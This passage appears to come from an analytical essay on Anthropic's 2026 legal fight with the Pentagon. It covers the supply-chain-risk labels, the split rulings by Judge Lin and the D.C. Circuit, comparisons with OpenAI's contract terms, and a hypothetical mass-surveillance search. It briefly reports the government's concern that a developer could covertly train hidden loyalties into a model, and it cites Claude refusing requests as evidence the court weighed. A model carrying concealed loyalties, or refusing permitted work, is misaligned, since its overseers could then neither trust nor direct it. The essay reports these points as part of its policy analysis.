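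Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the rest of the government, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, since the Pentagon would be treating Claude as both too dangerous to buy and too important to lose. That may be a little unfair to Hegseth, because a buyer can think a product is excellent but its maker is unreliable.

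### The President's order and the two labels

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, apparently more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain-risk designation in a post that also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

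Civilian agencies that had no dispute with Anthropic over weapons obeyed quickly. The General Services Administration removed Claude from a shared government AI service, the federal personnel office blocked it, and the Treasury stopped using it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use Claude the day after the President's post.

Michael's four-page memo justifying the label is dated Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced it, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Michael had just called the company an unacceptable threat to national security, so it is hard to see why he still wanted a contract with it unless he saw the label partly as leverage.

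Hegseth relied on two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, allows the defense secretary to exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of the risk that an "adversary" might tamper with them. Congress passed it because it feared that a global supply chain would let attackers hide sabotage in military computer systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security and covers similar tampering by "any person". On 9 March Anthropic challenged the label under the first statute, along with the President's order, before Lin in San Francisco. It challenged the label under the second directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

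### The government's argument

In his memo, Michael described a risk that had grown in steps. Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law and, he said, asked for a role in approving operations. It then argued its case in the press while private talks continued, and during active operations its leaders questioned how the military was using Claude. He concluded that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

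Michael at first told the court that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. The government stopped making that claim after Anthropic produced evidence that it could do neither. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic could secretly train its "moral and policy judgments" into the next version before delivering it. At a hearing on 30 July, they said that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, Michigan Public reported.

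The second argument is much better than the first. The risk it describes resembles the hidden loyalties that Forethought's coup researchers fear. The Pentagon tests each new Claude with prompts that imitate real tasks, but no set of prompts covers every situation in a war. This is equally true of OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models, though, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque model. That left "trust" as its reason for treating Anthropic differently, and its evidence for distrusting the company was largely that it had argued in public.

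The government also argued that the Pentagon could not just stop buying Claude, because the model might still reach military systems inside a subcontractor's product. Lin replied that Michael's memo had never mentioned this, and that ordinary rules already stop contractors from hiring subcontractors whom the government has barred. But the rule she quoted exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, and a contractor could argue that Claude is one. The Pentagon may therefore have needed to do more than cancel its own contracts. It did not need to ban contractors' private dealings with Anthropic, and its lawyers later admitted that Hegseth had no legal power to do so.

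On free speech, the government pointed out that Amodei had written about AI safety for years without penalty, and that Michael kept negotiating after the company made the dispute public. The government's lawyers said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. It argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage, and a very similar argument later won.

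### The rulings of March and April

On 26 March Lin blocked the President's order, Hegseth's ban and the first label until she could decide the case. She delayed her order for seven days so that the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). The government appealed but never asked for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court had ruled.

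Three judges in Washington declined on 8 April to suspend the second label. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The order applied only until a final decision, which the judges agreed should come quickly.

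Together the two rulings shut Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but let it keep working with other agencies. MeriTalk reported that defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it in other work. These restrictions were much narrower than those Trump and Hegseth had announced.

### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

In the free-speech part of her final ruling, issued on 27 August, Lin distinguished between the government acting as a customer and acting as a ruler. Courts give officials more room to react to speech by their own employees and contractors than to speech by the public, and cancelling a contract would normally fall under that more lenient test. Lin held that ordering every agency to stop using a product, and ordering private firms to cut ties unrelated to military work, went far beyond a customer's powers.

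Lin therefore applied the ordinary test. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment, and Lin found the evidence in the posts, where Hegseth complained of the company's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The government then had to show that it would have taken the same action without those statements. It failed, partly because nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public. The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while the two limits were in force.

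Lin also found that the government should have told Anthropic about the accusation and heard its reply before acting. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had required the same for Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had put on a list of Chinese military companies. Lin saw no good reason to give an American supplier less protection. A hearing would also have let Anthropic correct the memo's mistake about its access to Claude.

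Finally, she held that § 3252 did not apply to Anthropic, because Congress had written it for covert sabotage and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The law also requires the secretary to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they would not be enough, and Hegseth's letters to the committees contained no such discussion. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, wrote it instead. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

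### Why the appeals court upheld the other label

The first label was now void, but the second remained in force. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's judgment. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the court relied on the difference between "adversary" and "any person". The court did not say that Lin had misread the statute in her case.

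| Question | Lin, on § 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, on § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier have hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Were milder measures available? | The Pentagon never seriously considered them | The Pentagon showed that none would work |
| Did the missing procedures matter? | Yes | No, the error was harmless |
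| Result | Label cancelled, permanent injunction | Label stands |

The majority gave the Pentagon the benefit of the doubt wherever the law was unclear, because national security was at stake. It accepted that Anthropic could not access or change Claude after delivery, but thought it enough that the company trains the model and can supply new versions. It also relied on evidence that Claude had refused requests, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems. Steptoe reports that the court also cited a claim by Anthropic that a possible operation would break Claude's terms of use. Lin found that, in what may be the same episode, Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that he had no objection.

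The judges' politics explain only part of the split. Biden appointed Lin and Trump appointed the two judges in the majority, but George H. W. Bush appointed the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson. She thought § 4713 requires malicious intent too.

The second row of the table matters most to a developer wondering whether it can refuse. Lin said the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the Constitution forbids. The appeals court in Washington said the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected its terms, and that the law allows it to act for that reason. This ruling cleared Hegseth of retaliation, but its reasoning leaves less protection for refusal itself. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the statute against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its plans.

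Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

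Michael gave no hint of a settlement on CNBC on 20 November. Freedom Bunker reported that he said the label was right because Anthropic's terms of service rule out battlefield management and weapons development, and the firms in the Pentagon's supply chain are weapons developers. Those bans are in Anthropic's public policy, but the company had been willing to drop most of its limits in the talks, so his complaint does not describe what it finally refused. The complaint may still be fair for contractors that buy Claude on the public terms.

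### What the Pentagon may still do

Neither court ordered the Pentagon to use Claude, and Lin said it could choose whichever AI supplier it liked. Anthropic did not ask either court to strike down the "any lawful use" standard, so the Pentagon can keep requiring it of every AI supplier.

The Washington ruling also allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its contracts and subcontracts. According to Mondaq, contractors only have to remove Claude once a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Lin's injunction still prevents the government from enforcing the wider bans. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* predicted an appeal against her August ruling, but National Law Review reported no further action in the case.

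A court can do less about informal pressure. Lin observed that the Pentagon has wide freedom in choosing contractors, so it could enforce Hegseth's ban by declining to sign new contracts with companies that deal with Anthropic. A contractor that lost work this way would find it very hard to prove why.

### The terms that rivals accepted

OpenAI's published limits look at least as strict as the two that Anthropic tried to keep.

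| | What Anthropic tried to keep | What OpenAI says its contract rules out | What "any lawful use" rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Mass surveillance of Americans | Mass domestic surveillance | Surveillance that breaks the law |
| Weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare | Directing autonomous weapons | Uses that break the law |
| Automated decisions | No separate limit in dispute | High-stakes automated decisions | Decisions that break the law |
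| Who might notice a breach | The Pentagon's own staff, since Anthropic cannot see prompts | The Pentagon's staff, and perhaps OpenAI engineers working with units | The Pentagon's staff |

The Pentagon signed with OpenAI on the day it punished Anthropic. There are two obvious explanations. OpenAI's clauses may only restate what law and Pentagon policy already require, in which case the Pentagon conceded nothing. Or the two companies' limits may be about equally strict, and the Pentagon may have objected to Anthropic itself rather than its terms.

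Amodei partly believed both explanations. In an internal memo that The Information published, he called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and said the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump. He was writing about a competitor while his own company was in conflict with the government, so his opinion of OpenAI's contract is weak evidence by itself. Michael's "very close" email is better evidence for the second explanation, because it suggests that the two sides were near agreement. The signed text of both contracts would settle the matter, but neither has been published in full.

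Less is known about the other companies' terms. An anonymous source said that one of the 2026 agreements calls for human oversight of AI that acts on its own. If so, the Pentagon sometimes accepts specific conditions.

### Why "lawful" and a named ban can differ

The two kinds of clause can lead to different results when an agency buys location data. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the government generally needs a warrant to get an extended record of a person's location from a phone company. The case did not deal with records that an agency buys from a data broker, as the Defense Intelligence Agency has done.

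Suppose an analyst has purchased location data covering 50 million American phones. She asks a model to find every phone that was at both of two protests, use each phone's overnight location to identify its owner, and rank the owners by how many protests they attend. This would take a team of people months, but a model might do it in an afternoon.

"Any lawful use" terms would allow the search unless a law forbids it, and the analyst's lawyer may find none that clearly does, since the agency bought the file legally. The military's internal rules on Americans' data would probably restrict some of the work, but the Pentagon can rewrite those rules. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans would cover the search, which is plainly mass surveillance, even if the Pentagon changed its rules or a new lawyer read the statute differently.

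The named ban has its own problems. If the analyst wanted to follow one foreign spy's phone through the same file, the search would run over 50 million Americans' records, and a cautious official might think the ban forbids it. The Pentagon would not want to ask a supplier for permission in such a case. The ban also depends on how the contract defines surveillance. If the contract defined it as collecting information unlawfully, the protest search would be allowed despite the ban. This applies to Anthropic's limit as much as to OpenAI's.

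Neither clause enforces itself. A named ban mainly makes it easier to object. An inspector or a worried analyst can point to the contract and show that it bans a particular search, and the company has grounds to end the deal if it finds out. Under "any lawful use", the same person has to show that someone broke the law, on a question the courts have not settled.

The gap is similar for weapons. No American statute bans weapons that choose their own targets, so "any lawful use" permits them if the military follows the laws of war and its own directives. If Congress banned them, the gap would close because both clauses would then forbid their use.

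### What the refusal cost

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, sued the government and raised a record sum on the stock market nine months later. The Pentagon could also do without Claude, though the switch took about eight months. Anthropic and the Pentagon had therefore not fused, if fusion means that neither side can refuse the other.

Refusing cost Anthropic much more than a contract. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the ban, and one partner whose contract was worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cut its defence-related revenue by at least half. The government replied that the company had kept growing, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her injunction had blocked most of the ban. Anthropic's success in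 2026 is therefore partly a result of the court's protection.

Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies said the punishment would discourage open debate about the technology's dangers. After her August ruling, the head of one business group said it had removed uncertainty for companies that work with the government, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The appeals court restored much of that uncertainty a month later.

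The rivals' quick arrival is weak evidence of fusion, because competitors rush to replace a supplier in any market. The punishment is stronger evidence that this was not routine procurement. Amodei had offered to help with an orderly departure, so the Pentagon could have changed supplier quietly and had the same replacement models in place by the autumn. Instead, the President cut Anthropic off from agencies with no connection to weapons, and Hegseth tried to cut it off from private customers.

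The dispute looks more like one side trying to dominate the other than like the two sides merging. The contest account fits it best, since it predicts public quarrels and retaliation beyond the contract. But people developed that account partly by watching this dispute, so the fit is only modest evidence for it. A similar fight between the Pentagon and another developer would be a fairer test.

The administration also did not consistently treat Anthropic as an enemy. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos. Anthropic had many other customers, the money for a long lawsuit, and evidently something that the government wanted badly enough to overlook the label. A smaller developer that sold mainly to the Pentagon would have none of these advantages, and under the September ruling the Pentagon could exclude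 it without showing that the developer meant any harm.
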